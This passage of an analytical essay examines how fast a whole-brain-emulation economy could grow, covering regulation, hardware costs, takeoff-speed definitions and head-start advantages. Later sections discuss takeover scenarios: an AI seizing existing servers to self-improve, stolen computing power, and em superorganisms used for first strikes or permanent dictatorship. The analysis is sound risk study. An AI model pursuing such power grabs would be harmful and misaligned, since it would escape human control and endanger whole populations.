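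Caplan also treats very different growth rates alike. The evidence on factories and construction supports his doubts about monthly doubling. His claim that output will never double in a year is harder to defend, since the engineering estimates are close to a year. In the comments on his shorter assessment at Econlib, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which part of the infrastructure could never double in a year, however advanced the technology. Caplan's list of bottlenecks is too general to answer that. His doubt that the growth rate could even double is harder still to defend. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades, despite heavy regulation and scarce resources, though it could borrow technology already developed elsewhere.

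### Could rules hold everywhere?

*The Age of Em* can't settle how lawmakers would respond, because Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He argues that restricting copies would take strong global coordination and extensive surveillance. In 2008 he predicted that a ban without harsh worldwide enforcement would create a sprawling black market.

A black market could keep some ems running, but it could hardly produce explosive growth. A thousand ems at 440 watts each would use as much power as a few hundred American homes, so their owner could hide them in an ordinary building. But a fast-growing economy also needs power stations, mines and chip plants, which are impossible to hide, so it would need the protection of at least one government.

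Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth from AI, because the economic and military rewards would be so large. Large AI systems are fairly easy to regulate while they need huge amounts of computing, but as software and chips improve, enforcement would need ever wider surveillance. They therefore expect AI regulation to resemble the control of nuclear weapons, which has been patchy and has not stopped their spread. They think nuclear power is a poorer comparison, because countries have less to gain from abandoning shared restrictions on it.

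Erdil and Besiroglu's main historical case is Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. An em would be easier to smuggle, because a single file contains both the worker and the skills. But Britain was trying to keep a profitable technology to itself, so the case is weak evidence about what would happen if most governments wanted to prevent the growth altogether. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that there are few good precedents, and that visible failures of AI systems could frighten people into acting.

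The faster an em economy grew, the less time other governments would have to react. Suppose a country with 0.1% of world output welcomed ems while the rest of the world kept doubling its output every 15 years. If the country's output doubled every month, it would match the rest of the world's in ten months. If it doubled every 18 months, that would take nearly 17 years, long enough for other governments to change their own rules or put pressure on the country.

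To produce as much as the present world economy with the same energy per unit of output, the country would also need about 20 terawatts of power, or roughly 500,000 square kilometres of Binder's solar panels, which is about the area of Spain. A city-state would have to import most of its energy, metals and chip-making machines, and it could not smuggle in millions of tonnes of copper. Other countries could therefore slow its growth by refusing to sell. A country the size of the United States or China would be much harder to stop.

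### Rules that already limit output

In parts of today's economy, rules limit output more than technology does. For example, cheaper builders don't add homes where zoning forbids them. Tesla's fast construction of its Shanghai plant also suggests that permits and organisation account for much of the time construction normally takes. Cheap workers would not remove such limits by themselves.

Some rules, such as zoning, fix how much of something anyone can produce. Others reserve work for humans, like the laws Erdil and Besiroglu imagine, which would keep unsupervised AI out of courtrooms and hospitals. Reserving work limits output less, because more people can move into the reserved jobs. The table applies the bottleneck model's ceilings on output, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

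| Share of the economy covered | Ceiling if rules freeze the quantity | Ceiling if rules reserve the work for people |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times present output | 400 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 16 times |

Ems wouldn't need hospitals or restaurants, so laws about services for people would mainly limit what people consume. Rules on land, power lines, mines and factories would affect ems directly. Slow approval wouldn't necessarily rule out fast growth, since firms could apply early for many projects at once. But if approval took a year and output doubled monthly, each year's applications would have to cover 4,096 times the existing capacity, which few authorities would approve.

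Ems could also do the authorities' work. An em official running at a thousand times human speed could do a year of paperwork in about nine hours. Court cases, public consultations and elections would still take as long as they do now if human judges and voters kept their roles. Hanson expects an em economy to push slow human committees and regulators aside, but a government would have to let that happen.

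Voters would have the most influence before fast growth began. Hanson estimated in 2008 that output could start doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth. Many parliamentary terms are longer than that, and the em era, which he expects to last a year or two, could pass between two elections. People who live on wages, especially those with little capital, would have good reason to oppose ems in advance.

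### Who would buy the output?

Ems would push down human wages, but the economy would still have enough customers if the people who received income wanted to spend or invest it. Whatever a buyer pays becomes income for somebody, including the owners of hardware and land. Hanson notes that income per person could rise rapidly even as wages collapsed, if people kept a constant share of all capital.

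In the comments on Caplan's first review at Econlib, Bill Woolsey asked what ems would produce and for whom. Would they serve retired humans, build computers to house more ems, or make games and music that would soon be worth little? Hanson replied that an em economy is a subsistence economy, so most of its output would be what ems need to keep running, such as computers, energy, cooling and buildings. Similarly, farmers in farming societies and their families ate most of the grain they grew.

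Human consumption could also absorb several doublings. Providing each of the world's 8 billion people with a million dollars' worth of consumption a year would take about 70 times today's world product, or six doublings. Beyond that, more consumption might be worth very little to them. This would raise a in the savers' equation, so human owners would require a much higher return to keep investing. Some might continue anyway for status or power, or to keep up with a rival country.

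Who owns the capital therefore affects growth. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson reports Caplan's view that ems would be slaves and own nothing, so humans would hold all the wealth, but Hanson expects the human share of income to shrink slowly. Ems who owned capital might use their savings to make more copies of themselves, and might value each new copy's life as much as the last one's. Consumption per em would then not have to rise, so g would be zero or negative and the required return no more than about 3%. If such ems owned most of the capital, a lack of saving or of customers would do little to slow the economy.

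## How quickly would costly first emulations become most of the workforce?

Ems would have to take over much of the world's work before they could own most of its capital, and the first ones may cost far more than the people they could replace. How long they stay too expensive depends on whether whole-brain scanning, brain-cell modeling, or cheap computing matures last.

If cheap computing is the last required technology to arrive, engineers could run an em on a huge computer years before any employer wanted one, and the cost of an em would then fall below the wages for one job after another. If scanning or modelling arrives last, computers may already be cheap when the first em works, and its owner could start copying it for ordinary jobs straight away.

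### If computing comes last

Suppose the first em costs $1 billion a year to run, which is about what it would cost on today's hardware. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a moderately detailed model of a human brain would need a computer about as capable as Colossus, a data centre that the AI company xAI built with 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each chip costs $30,000 and lasts three years, the chips alone cost $1 billion a year.

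Before this em could compete for a $50,000 job, its cost would have to halve a little more than 14 times. At Hanson's rate of one halving every two years, that would take almost 29 years. The last column of the table uses the much slower trend for computer memory.

| Yearly cost of one em | Halvings from $1 billion | Years, halving every 2 years | Years, halving every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
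| $10 million | 6.6 | 13 | 66 |
| $1 million | 10.0 | 20 | 100 |
| $200,000 | 12.3 | 25 | 123 |
| $50,000 | 14.3 | 29 | 143 |
| $25,000 | 15.3 | 31 | 153 |

For the first 20 years, an em would cost more than almost anyone earns. But most American jobs pay between $25,000 and $200,000 a year, and an em's cost would fall through that range in six years. A steady fall in price could therefore change who does the work fairly abruptly, after decades in which ems had almost no effect. If memory sets the price, the change would take 30 years instead of six.

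Employers might also switch a little earlier than the table implies. An em that worked twice as many hours as a person would be worth twice the wage, which would bring the date forward by the time it takes the cost of an em to halve.

### Hanson's model of job types

The comparison depends on the job as well as the wage, because people's advantage over machines is much larger in some jobs than in others. In his 1998 growth paper, Hanson ranks all jobs by that advantage, from smallest to largest. Machines do every job up to some point in the ranking, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, that point moves up the ranking, and displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs.

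At the border, a person costs as much as the machines that could do the same work. Hanson's equations then give the time machines need to go from 25% to 75% of job types:

time = (ln r + ln 3) / (g + p)

Here r is how many times larger the human advantage is at the 75% mark than at the 25% mark, g is the growth rate of output per person, and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. The ln 3 comes from crowding, since people go from three-quarters of the jobs to one-quarter.

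Hanson sets r at 3 and assumes that computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year. That gives 2.2 divided by 0.57, or just under four years. The 22% is an average for a period in which automation is speeding up growth, so using it assumes part of what the model is meant to explain. The table also shows the result with ordinary growth of 2%.

| Increase in human advantage (r) | Years, 22% growth | Years, 2% growth |
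|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 3 times | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 10 times | 6.0 | 9.3 |
| 100 times | 10 | 16 |

The choice of r matters more than the growth rate, and Hanson offers no measurement of it. His 3 is an example.

The four-year figure also requires many computers. In Hanson's model, the number of machine workers per person rises 27-fold over the period, doubling about every ten months. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has recently grown that fast, but chip makers would have to sustain that pace when machines were already a large part of the economy.

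### A plateau of jobs

In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson explains why r might be small for ems. He pictures tasks as a landscape. The highest ground holds the tasks where people have the greatest advantage, such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing, and machines do the tasks that are under water. As machines improve or get cheaper, the water rises, usually flooding a few more tasks at a time. But if it reached the edge of a wide plateau, a small further rise would flood a huge number of jobs at once.

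Ordinary software probably doesn't face such a plateau, because it can be superhuman at arithmetic and very bad at folding laundry. An em has roughly the same mix of strengths and weaknesses as a person, so if an em accountant is cheap enough to replace a human one, an em lawyer probably is too. In the formula, r is then close to 1 and the transition takes two or three years.

The argument works better for desk jobs than for manual ones. An em that repairs roofs needs a robot body as well as a computer, and at $100,000 for an industrial robot, the body could cost more than the computer. Ems would then replace workers in at least two stages, starting with office work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, cognitive work makes up only a third of GDP, so ems could do nearly all office work while people still did most of the economy's work.

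Hanson's article also describes a much faster path, based on the shape of the Industrial Revolution. If the next transition were proportionally as gradual, output would be doubling every year within three years of visibly departing from the trend, and might then grow a million-fold in two more years. He thinks a transition like the start of farming would be even more sudden.

A million-fold rise in two years is 20 doublings, or one every five weeks on average. Even if the economy could use all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, it would have to cut its energy use per unit of output by a factor of about 170. The job-type model doesn't support this path either, because its output per person only slightly more than doubles in the four years that machines take to go from a quarter to three-quarters of jobs.

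### If scanning or modelling comes last

While scientists struggle with scans or cell models, computers keep getting cheaper. Suppose a working em arrives ten years after its running cost would have dropped to $50,000 a year. If that cost halves every two years, the em costs about $1,600 a year to run and earns that back in under two weeks.

Every investor would want such workers, so the price of suitable computers would jump. The supply of chips, rather than their normal price, would then limit how many ems could work. In early 2026, Nvidia's chips could have run 10 million ems at 10^15 operations per second each, while the world has about 3.5 billion human workers. If the number of chips kept doubling every ten months, ems could match the human workforce in about seven years. If each em needed 10^18 operations per second, this would take 15 years. Without more efficient chips, those ems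 would use about 75 times as much energy as the world uses now.

Those years of chip production could pass before anyone had a working em. If modelling took 20 more years and the number of chips had kept growing, enough hardware for a workforce of ems might already be running other software. Its owners could switch to ems as fast as they could install them and find them work.

Hanson guessed in 2008 that the cost of an emulation would fall from millions of dollars for the first copy to thousands for the millionth. That fits this case better than a long wait for cheap computers does. A million copies is about 20 doublings, and a thousandfold fall in cost is about ten halvings, so the cost would halve each time the number of emulations quadrupled. If the number doubled every month, the cost would fall from millions to thousands in 20 months. If computing were instead the last technology to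 be ready, and its cost halved every two years, the same fall would take 20 years.

### Sandberg's simulation

*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) combines these possibilities by simulating 100,000 futures. For each, it randomly draws how much of the brain's detail an em needs, how much a project can spend on the computer ($1 million to $1 billion), how computing prices develop, and when scanning and modelling succeed. The first em arrives when the last requirement is met.

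Sandberg guessed the inputs for scanning and modelling. He assumed that serious work on scanning whole brains would begin within 30 years and take about ten years to succeed, as a large engineering project might. He gave modelling a much wider range because nobody can tell in advance how hard an open scientific problem is.

He ran the simulation with three forecasts of computing prices. Two are based on different historical data and eventually level off, and the third follows a steady exponential trend.

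| Computing forecast | Median arrival, if ems arrive | Computing last | Scanning last | Modelling last | Computers never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, 2006 data | 2064 | 56% | 8% | 35% | 20% |
| Levels off, 2001 data | 2059 | 32% | 17% | 51% | 51% |
| Steady exponential | 2115 | usually | rarely | rarely | none |

The most likely bottleneck switches from computing to modelling when Sandberg changes only the historical price data. So the 56% figure is weak evidence that computing will come last, and Sandberg himself says readers should be very skeptical of the predictions.

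Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that an earlier version made the cost of computing approach a permanent floor by about 2040, which he considered too soon. The steady exponential has no floor, but it delays the first em by half a century. It follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster improvement after 2000, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the recent pace continued.

Sandberg's simulation is more useful for estimating how many ems $1 million of hardware could run on the first day. He reckons that ems start to compete with people at roughly one em per $1 million. If computing power is the last required technology to arrive, the number is between one-thousandth and one, because the first project buys the smallest computer that can run an em. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the rate Hanson uses, ems would become competitive between zero and 20 years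 after they first arrive.

If scanning or modelling is the last technology to be ready, $1 million may be enough to run hundreds of ems immediately, and in the more extreme futures it is enough to run billions. In those futures, the brain turns out to be unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes late. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take them. He compares them to a scenario in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*, a 2010 paper he wrote with Carl Shulman, in which hardware is already plentiful when the software arrives.

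The order also affects how much warning people get. If computing is the bottleneck, researchers will have emulated smaller animals for years, and anyone can track the falling price of a human em. If modelling is the bottleneck, the breakthrough could come after decades of apparent failure, when most people have stopped paying attention. If scanning is the bottleneck, the first em workforce might consist of copies of very few people, because few brains would have been scanned.

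### Where the research stands

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. These researchers have made the clearest progress on wiring maps, which show every neuron in a piece of brain and the synapses between them.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring map in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | about 300 | Complete, in about ten animals |
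| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain, only partly checked |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked |

Imaging one whole human brain at this resolution would take about 30,000 electron microscopes a decade. Checking the computer's tracing of each neuron has cost more than the imaging. The total cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish, but at $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion.

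The price may be about to fall much further. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that human checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for a map of the mouse brain. He sees a way to make the whole map in five years for $100 million. The new methods swell the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve its finest parts, mark each neuron with a distinct combination of proteins, and leave most of the checking to AI. Nobody has yet used them together on a whole mouse brain. If they worked and the cost rose in proportion to brain volume, a map of the human brain would cost about $240 billion.

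Spread over a billion copies, the cost of a $240 billion scan would add only $240 to the price of each worker. Expensive scanning can therefore delay the first emulation without making later ones expensive.

Modelling looks harder. A wiring map shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each one responds to a signal or how that response changes with experience. Scientists learn this by recording living neurons, but they have never recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. The best result for the worm is about half. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording every neuron in a human brain will never be feasible, so modellers will have to predict what a human cell does from its shape and chemistry.

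There is some evidence that a brain's structure can be used to predict how it functions. Holler and colleagues (2021) found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength. In 2024, a group at Berkeley built a model of the fruit fly's brain from its wiring map. When they fed a sugar signal into the model's taste neurons, the resulting activity roughly matched recordings from real flies. But they had to silence most of the model to get a clean feeding response, and it can't reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

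The worm is the best evidence that modelling will be slow. Scientists published its wiring map in 1986, and Schons points out that computers of that decade could already have run its neurons. Forty years later there is still no complete emulation of this 300-neuron animal, even though neither scanning nor computing power is the obstacle. He blames the lack of recordings, which are unusually hard to make in a tiny animal that constantly moves, so good models of larger animals may not be as far off as the worm suggests.

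Hanson guessed in IEEE Spectrum that cell models would take longest, and *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) listed tiny probes for gathering neural data as one of the two most uncertain requirements. Later evidence supports both judgments.

Computing isn't ready either. Lu and colleagues at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion very simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, but the simulation ran at best 65 times slower than a real brain, and they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan. Schons estimates that even the simplest human-scale model would need 20,000 such chips, which would spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory. If each chip costs $30,000, spread over three years, the chips would cost $200 million a year. That cost would have to halve about 12 times to match a $50,000 wage.

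Even the moderately detailed model that would need a Colossus leaves out the slow changes in synapses that store long-term memories. An em without these changes could not learn a new job. It might still do short tasks that its original knew well if its owner started a fresh copy each time, but most employers want workers who remember what they did the day before.

Better software could make emulations cheaper to run. Most present simulations update every synapse thousands of times a second, even when no signal has arrived. Updating a synapse only when a signal arrives could reduce the computation by a factor of a hundred or more, equivalent to at least six halvings of the cost. The reduction is smaller when many neurons fire at once.

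Schons thinks a human emulation is plausible in the next few decades. The Allen Institute also puts it a few decades away, but one of its scientists helped write the 2025 report, so its estimate adds little independent evidence. If the models took 30 years to develop and computing costs halved every two years, the $1 billion em would cost about $30,000 a year when it first worked, less than most American workers earn. Ems could then spread as fast as manufacturers could supply chips and bodies. If memory prices kept halving only once a decade, the same em would cost $125 million a year, and employers would have to wait for cheaper computers.

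## Does explosive output from human-level minds count as a slow or a fast takeoff?

Ems could fill most jobs within a few years, and output could then double every few months, without any em being smarter than the person it was copied from. Writers on advanced AI call the transition to an economy transformed by machine minds a *takeoff*, but they disagree about what makes one fast. Some look at how quickly machine intelligence grows, others look at how quickly output grows, and others care most about whether one project or country would pull far ahead of everyone else.

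### Timing intelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to Daniel Kokotajlo's summary of Bostrom's categories in a study for the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

On this measure, the takeoff begins when the first em works, and it could last a long time. In Hanson's scenario nobody can redesign an em, and he points out in IEEE Spectrum that his growth forecast doesn't depend on how fast machines become more intelligent. If smarter minds took another 30 years to arrive, the takeoff would be slow by Bostrom's definition, even if output had risen 4,096-fold in the first year.

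But the takeoff might also be short on Bostrom's measure, which is the time from human-level minds to superintelligence. An em that runs at a thousand times human speed can do 30 years of thinking in 11 days, and some people would already call that superintelligence. Even if it isn't, large numbers of such ems could work on designing better minds. An em economy is therefore a slow takeoff on this measure only if designing better minds is very hard or requires experiments that can't be sped up.

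Davidson uses a different measure in a later report for Coefficient Giving, because he thinks the main disagreement concerns the period before machines reach human level. He measures how long AI takes to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating 100%, counting tasks only when there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does them. The first working em could do nearly all desk jobs, so the time would depend mostly on the supply of hardware. If the number of ems doubled every ten months, as the computing power of Nvidia's chips has recently done, the fivefold increase from 20% to 100% would take about two years.

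### Christiano's test

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

Hanson's 2008 path, in which the economy begins to double annually within three years of leaving its old trend, turns out to be a borderline case. Suppose the growth rate rises exponentially during those three years and keeps rising at the same pace afterwards. Measured in doublings per year, it is

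(1/15) × 15^(t/3)

where t is the number of years since growth left the trend. Adding up the growth gives these dates:

| Comparison | Longer doubling ends | Shorter doubling begins | Shorter doubling ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years against one | Year 2.9 | Year 2.5 | Year 3.5 |
| Eight years against two | Year 2.5 | Year 1.1 | Year 3.1 |

On Hanson's path, the four-year doubling ends after the one-year doubling begins but before it ends, so whether the takeoff is slow or fast depends on what "before" means. Kokotajlo requires the longer doubling to end before the shorter one begins. Hanson's path misses that condition by about five months, which makes it a fast takeoff. If the longer doubling only has to end before the shorter one ends, the takeoff is slow.

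The looser reading is almost useless, though, because nearly every path satisfies it. If output doubles in one year and also grew in the three years before, it more than doubled over the four years. A four-year doubling must therefore have finished slightly before the one-year doubling did, however sudden the jump was. Only the stricter reading separates gradual paths from abrupt ones.

Even under the stricter reading, small changes to Hanson's path alter the result. If the growth rate rises exponentially, the takeoff counts as slow when the rate rises by a factor of less than 1.93 a year, and on Hanson's path the factor is about 2.5. The takeoff would be slow if the climb from a 15-year to a one-year doubling time took a little over four years instead of three. It would also be slow if the growth rate rose in a straight line over the three years, since the four-year doubling would then end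 at about year 2.2. Hanson's sentence about the path doesn't specify its shape closely enough to determine whether the takeoff is slow or fast.

His 18-month model passes the test because an economy that doubles every 18 months at its fastest never doubles within a year. It would pass even if growth jumped to that rate overnight. Such a jump would fail the version of the test that compares doubling times of eight and two years. To pass that version, the tenfold rise in the growth rate would have to take about seven years.

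Kokotajlo also applied the test to estimates of past world output. He found one failure between 4000 and 3000 BC, when output doubled in 1,000 years without first having doubled over 4,000 years, and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. The Industrial Revolution passes the test, so a fast takeoff would have a precedent only in the period with the least reliable estimates.

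### Would cheaper or worse versions come first?

A reply under *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, gives a simpler way to apply the test. Suppose machines are perfect substitutes for people, so that total output is machine output plus human output, and machine output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when machine output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, because the total goes from 2 to 4 times human output. In the four years before that, machine output rises from about 1% to 100% of human output, which roughly doubles the total, and any growth in human output makes it a full doubling. A yearly tripling of machine output is therefore the boundary between a slow takeoff and a fast one.

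Hanson treats ems as nearly perfect substitutes, so the rule suits them fairly well. If the number of ems doubles every ten months, their output rises about 2.3-fold a year and the takeoff is slow. If scientists finish the brain models late, when suitable computers are already plentiful, the number of ems could far more than triple in their first year, and the takeoff would be fast. The rule leaves out shortages of other capital and the ways people and machines make each other more productive. According to the reply, both should slow a takeoff.

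Christiano expects a slow takeoff mainly because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually comes first. If the worse version is nearly as useful, the economy speeds up before the full version exists. Yudkowsky disagreed in a 2021 exchange with Christiano, arguing that a forerunner can contain 95% of the technology without having even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees, for instance, share most of the human brain's design but build nothing like a nuclear plant. He expects world output to stay on trend until a powerful AI abruptly ends the world as we know it, partly because regulation keeps weaker systems from changing much. For example, a machine that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds little if approval still takes months.

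Both arguments partly apply to ems. A brain model that gets 95% of the cell types right may be too confused to do any job, so Yudkowsky's objection fits the scientific work well. But a working em that costs $1 million a year is also a worse version of one that costs $10,000, and it can do everything the cheaper one can. So a gradual takeoff is likely only if the price of ems falls gradually, which requires cheap computing to be the last technology to arrive.

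### An economic speed-up or an intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that Hanson's growth model and the intelligence explosion are separate ideas. An *intelligence explosion*, a term from the statistician I. J. Good, happens when a machine designs a smarter machine, which designs a smarter one still. Yudkowsky says that Hanson's model implies a doubling time on the order of months (its main example gives 18) and agrees that this is startling. But the model includes no mind smarter than any existing person, so it cannot be used to determine whether such a mind could invent better ones.

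He thinks this omission matters most because farming, science and computers all made people richer, but nobody could spend the gains on a larger brain, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. A machine could invest in all three. Growth curves from human history would then be a poor guide, since they describe economies in which minds stayed the same.

Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, although he warns against treating it as an analogy. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by the decay of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

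The length of each round of reinvestment matters just as much for machine minds. An em economy reinvests mainly by building chips, power stations and robots, so each round takes months. An AI that improves its own software or takes over existing servers doesn't have to wait for new hardware. Yudkowsky calls this faster case an "intelligence explosion" and the slower one, which he attributes to Hanson, an "intelligence combustion". In the slower case, he expects world output to double every one to twelve months and people to have some chance to react.

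The argument identifies a gap in Hanson's model, but it doesn't show how much difference smarter minds would make. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle", in which each equal gain in ability takes exponentially more computing power and self-improvement soon stops. His evidence against a fizzle comes largely from human evolution, which didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the comparison incredibly oversimplified. The evidence also concerns redesigned brains, and Hanson assumes that nobody knows how to redesign an em.

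That assumption might not last. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how people could improve ems without understanding them. Experimenters would give thousands or millions of copies different kinds of education, or alter their software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. They would keep the copies that performed best, use them as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Shulman expects most software changes to damage the mind, but a few might help.

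If each monthly generation were 5% more productive than the last, productivity would rise 80% in a year, which is negligible beside a 4,096-fold rise in output. But if the gains were in intelligence and continued, they could produce minds that Hanson's model leaves out.

### One project or the whole economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff on Hanson's blog from June to December 2008. Yudkowsky expects an AI to "go FOOM", meaning it becomes far smarter than anything else within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him. Hanson also forecasts enormous changes within weeks, and the book that collects the debate includes his chapter "Emulations Go Foom".

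Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree more deeply about where the growth happens. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* describes their later debate on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger part of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky argued that they would. Hanson replied that one team is very unlikely to find a design powerful enough to go from tiny to taking over the world in a few weeks.

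The 2008 article gives his underlying reason. A tractor or a building has thousands of parts, so even a huge improvement in one improves the whole only a little. Most improvements are small and come from the many people who build and use things. The world economy has more parts and contributors than anything else people have made, so it should improve most smoothly.

This is a good argument against one clever idea transforming everything, but it fits emulation poorly, because Hanson himself proposes emulation as one of the rare innovations that change the growth rate of the whole economy. He can still be right that many firms and countries would share the gains, because an em project needs chips, energy and customers from everyone else. How widely they would share them depends on how long the leader stays ahead.

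### What a head start is worth

If two regions of equal size follow the same path, but one starts earlier, the leader will be larger by a factor of

2^(lead / doubling time)

| Lead | Doubling every 15 years | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.004 | 1.04 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 6 months | 1.02 | 1.26 | 64 | 8,192 |
| 12 months | 1.05 | 1.59 | 4,096 | 67 million |

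If economies double every month, a region that starts six months before its rival is 64 times the rival's size when the rival starts, and it keeps that ratio for as long as both grow at the same rate. Six doublings take 90 years at today's pace, so a six-month delay, which would hardly matter now, would leave a country about as far behind as if it had industrialised 90 years late.

Whether the leader dominates the world also depends on its size at the start. A region with 1% of world output would have about 39% after six months of monthly doubling, if everyone else kept growing at the present rate. In Hanson's slower model, the same six months would raise its share only to 1.2%. How much to worry about a single winner therefore depends heavily on which of Hanson's two growth figures is right.

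Hanson's expectation of broad competition requires delays to shrink along with the doubling time. Some probably would, since a rival that buys or steals an em's file gets a trained worker at once, and foreign investors could own much of the leading region's capital. Other delays are harder to shorten, such as building a chip plant or changing a law. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make a similar point about AI in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they argue that if technology speeds up and human decisions don't, it is as if the decision-makers had been slowed down. If a parliament took six months to legalise ems, a rival whose economy doubled every month would gain a 64-fold lead.

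Shulman thinks that because an em economy might double in weeks, a nation with more productive ems could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power. Other nations might copy its rules to keep up, or the leading nation might become strong enough to disarm them. Hanson relied on the same prospect when he told Caplan that some governments would remove their obstacles to ems.

Shulman is more concerned about *superorganisms*, groups of related ems willing to be deleted for the group's sake. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with copies of one trusted em, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its loyalties changed. It could also take risks that no human society would accept. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90% of the attacker's population. To a superorganism, that might be no worse than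 the usual deletions. Replacing the lost 90% takes 3.3 doublings, which is a little over three months if the economy still doubles monthly, and 50 years at today's pace.

The same loyalty could help keep the peace. Two powers that distrusted each other could carry out inspections with joint teams of their own ems, and regularly restore the inspectors from saved copies so that they carried no secrets home. Shulman thinks that such agreements might grow into a single world authority. That authority could prevent destructive competition among ems or become a permanent dictatorship.

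Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that, in both species and human organisations, small groups share values closely and large ones much less. Copies that adapt to different jobs would also diverge, and nobody could merge what they had learned. An employer that kept going back to one saved mind would lose that specialised knowledge. Hanson argues that ordinary property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits Shulman describes, since an em could agree to the terms of its life before anyone copied it. He expects em organisations to be somewhat larger than today's, but not to span a civilisation.

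This is a strong reply to the claim that superorganisms would outcompete everyone else in ordinary business. It is less convincing for armies and police forces, where a ruler may care more about loyalty than innovation. A head start would also still be dangerous, because a nation 64 times as large as its rivals could dominate them even if its ems were selfish and traded freely with one another.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the risk from emulation probably depends on which technologies arrive first. They think emulation would generally be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. More tentatively, they suggest that scanning brains before scientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

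They also stress computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computing power is easy to steal. By the head-start formula, a project with enough chips for 1,000 ems that seized enough for a million would gain ten doublings at once without building any factories. That is equivalent to ten months of growth at one doubling a month.

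Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing emulation openly, with published methods and free software. That would shorten any one group's lead, since rivals could start from the same programs. But they say openness may be more dangerous than secrecy if computers can't be made secure, because anyone who could steal enough hardware could run ems on it.

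## Would the change feel gentle to people who are not emulated?

A parliament that took six months to legalise ems could leave its country far behind a rival, and ordinary people would also find their own decisions too slow. The table shows how many times output would double during four of these delays, using round figures of one year to pass a law, two years to retrain for a new job, four years between elections, and 30 years between choosing a pension and drawing it.

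| Decision | Doublings today | Every 18 months | Every month | Every week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a law | 0.07 | 0.7 | 12 | 52 |
| Retraining | 0.13 | 1.3 | 24 | 104 |
| One election to the next | 0.27 | 2.7 | 48 | 208 |
| Choosing a pension | 2 | 20 | 360 | 1,560 |

If the economy doubled every 18 months, a four-year term would contain as much growth as the past 40 years. A government could still react, but it would live with each mistake for the equivalent of several decades of growth. For a term to cover no more growth than it does now, elections would have to take place every five months, or every eight days if the economy doubled monthly.

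Most of the numbers in the last two columns could never occur, because growth would reach the limits on energy first. In those cases, growth would end before the decision took effect. A worker who enrolled in a two-year course when monthly doubling began might graduate after the em era had ended. An em running at a thousand times human speed could finish the same course in about 18 hours, if it needed no practice with physical objects, and its owner could then copy the trained em.

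Output is an imperfect measure of upheaval, though. Hanson says in *The Age of Em* that human lives don't change greatly, and he told Caplan in *Caplan on Age of Em* that very little happens to biological humans in that period. Most ems would live in a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to people. That is plausible for the first few doublings. But after about eight doublings, solar panels would cover all the land unless ems produced much more with each unit of energy, so even people in the countryside would notice a year of monthly doubling.

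### The same month at different speeds

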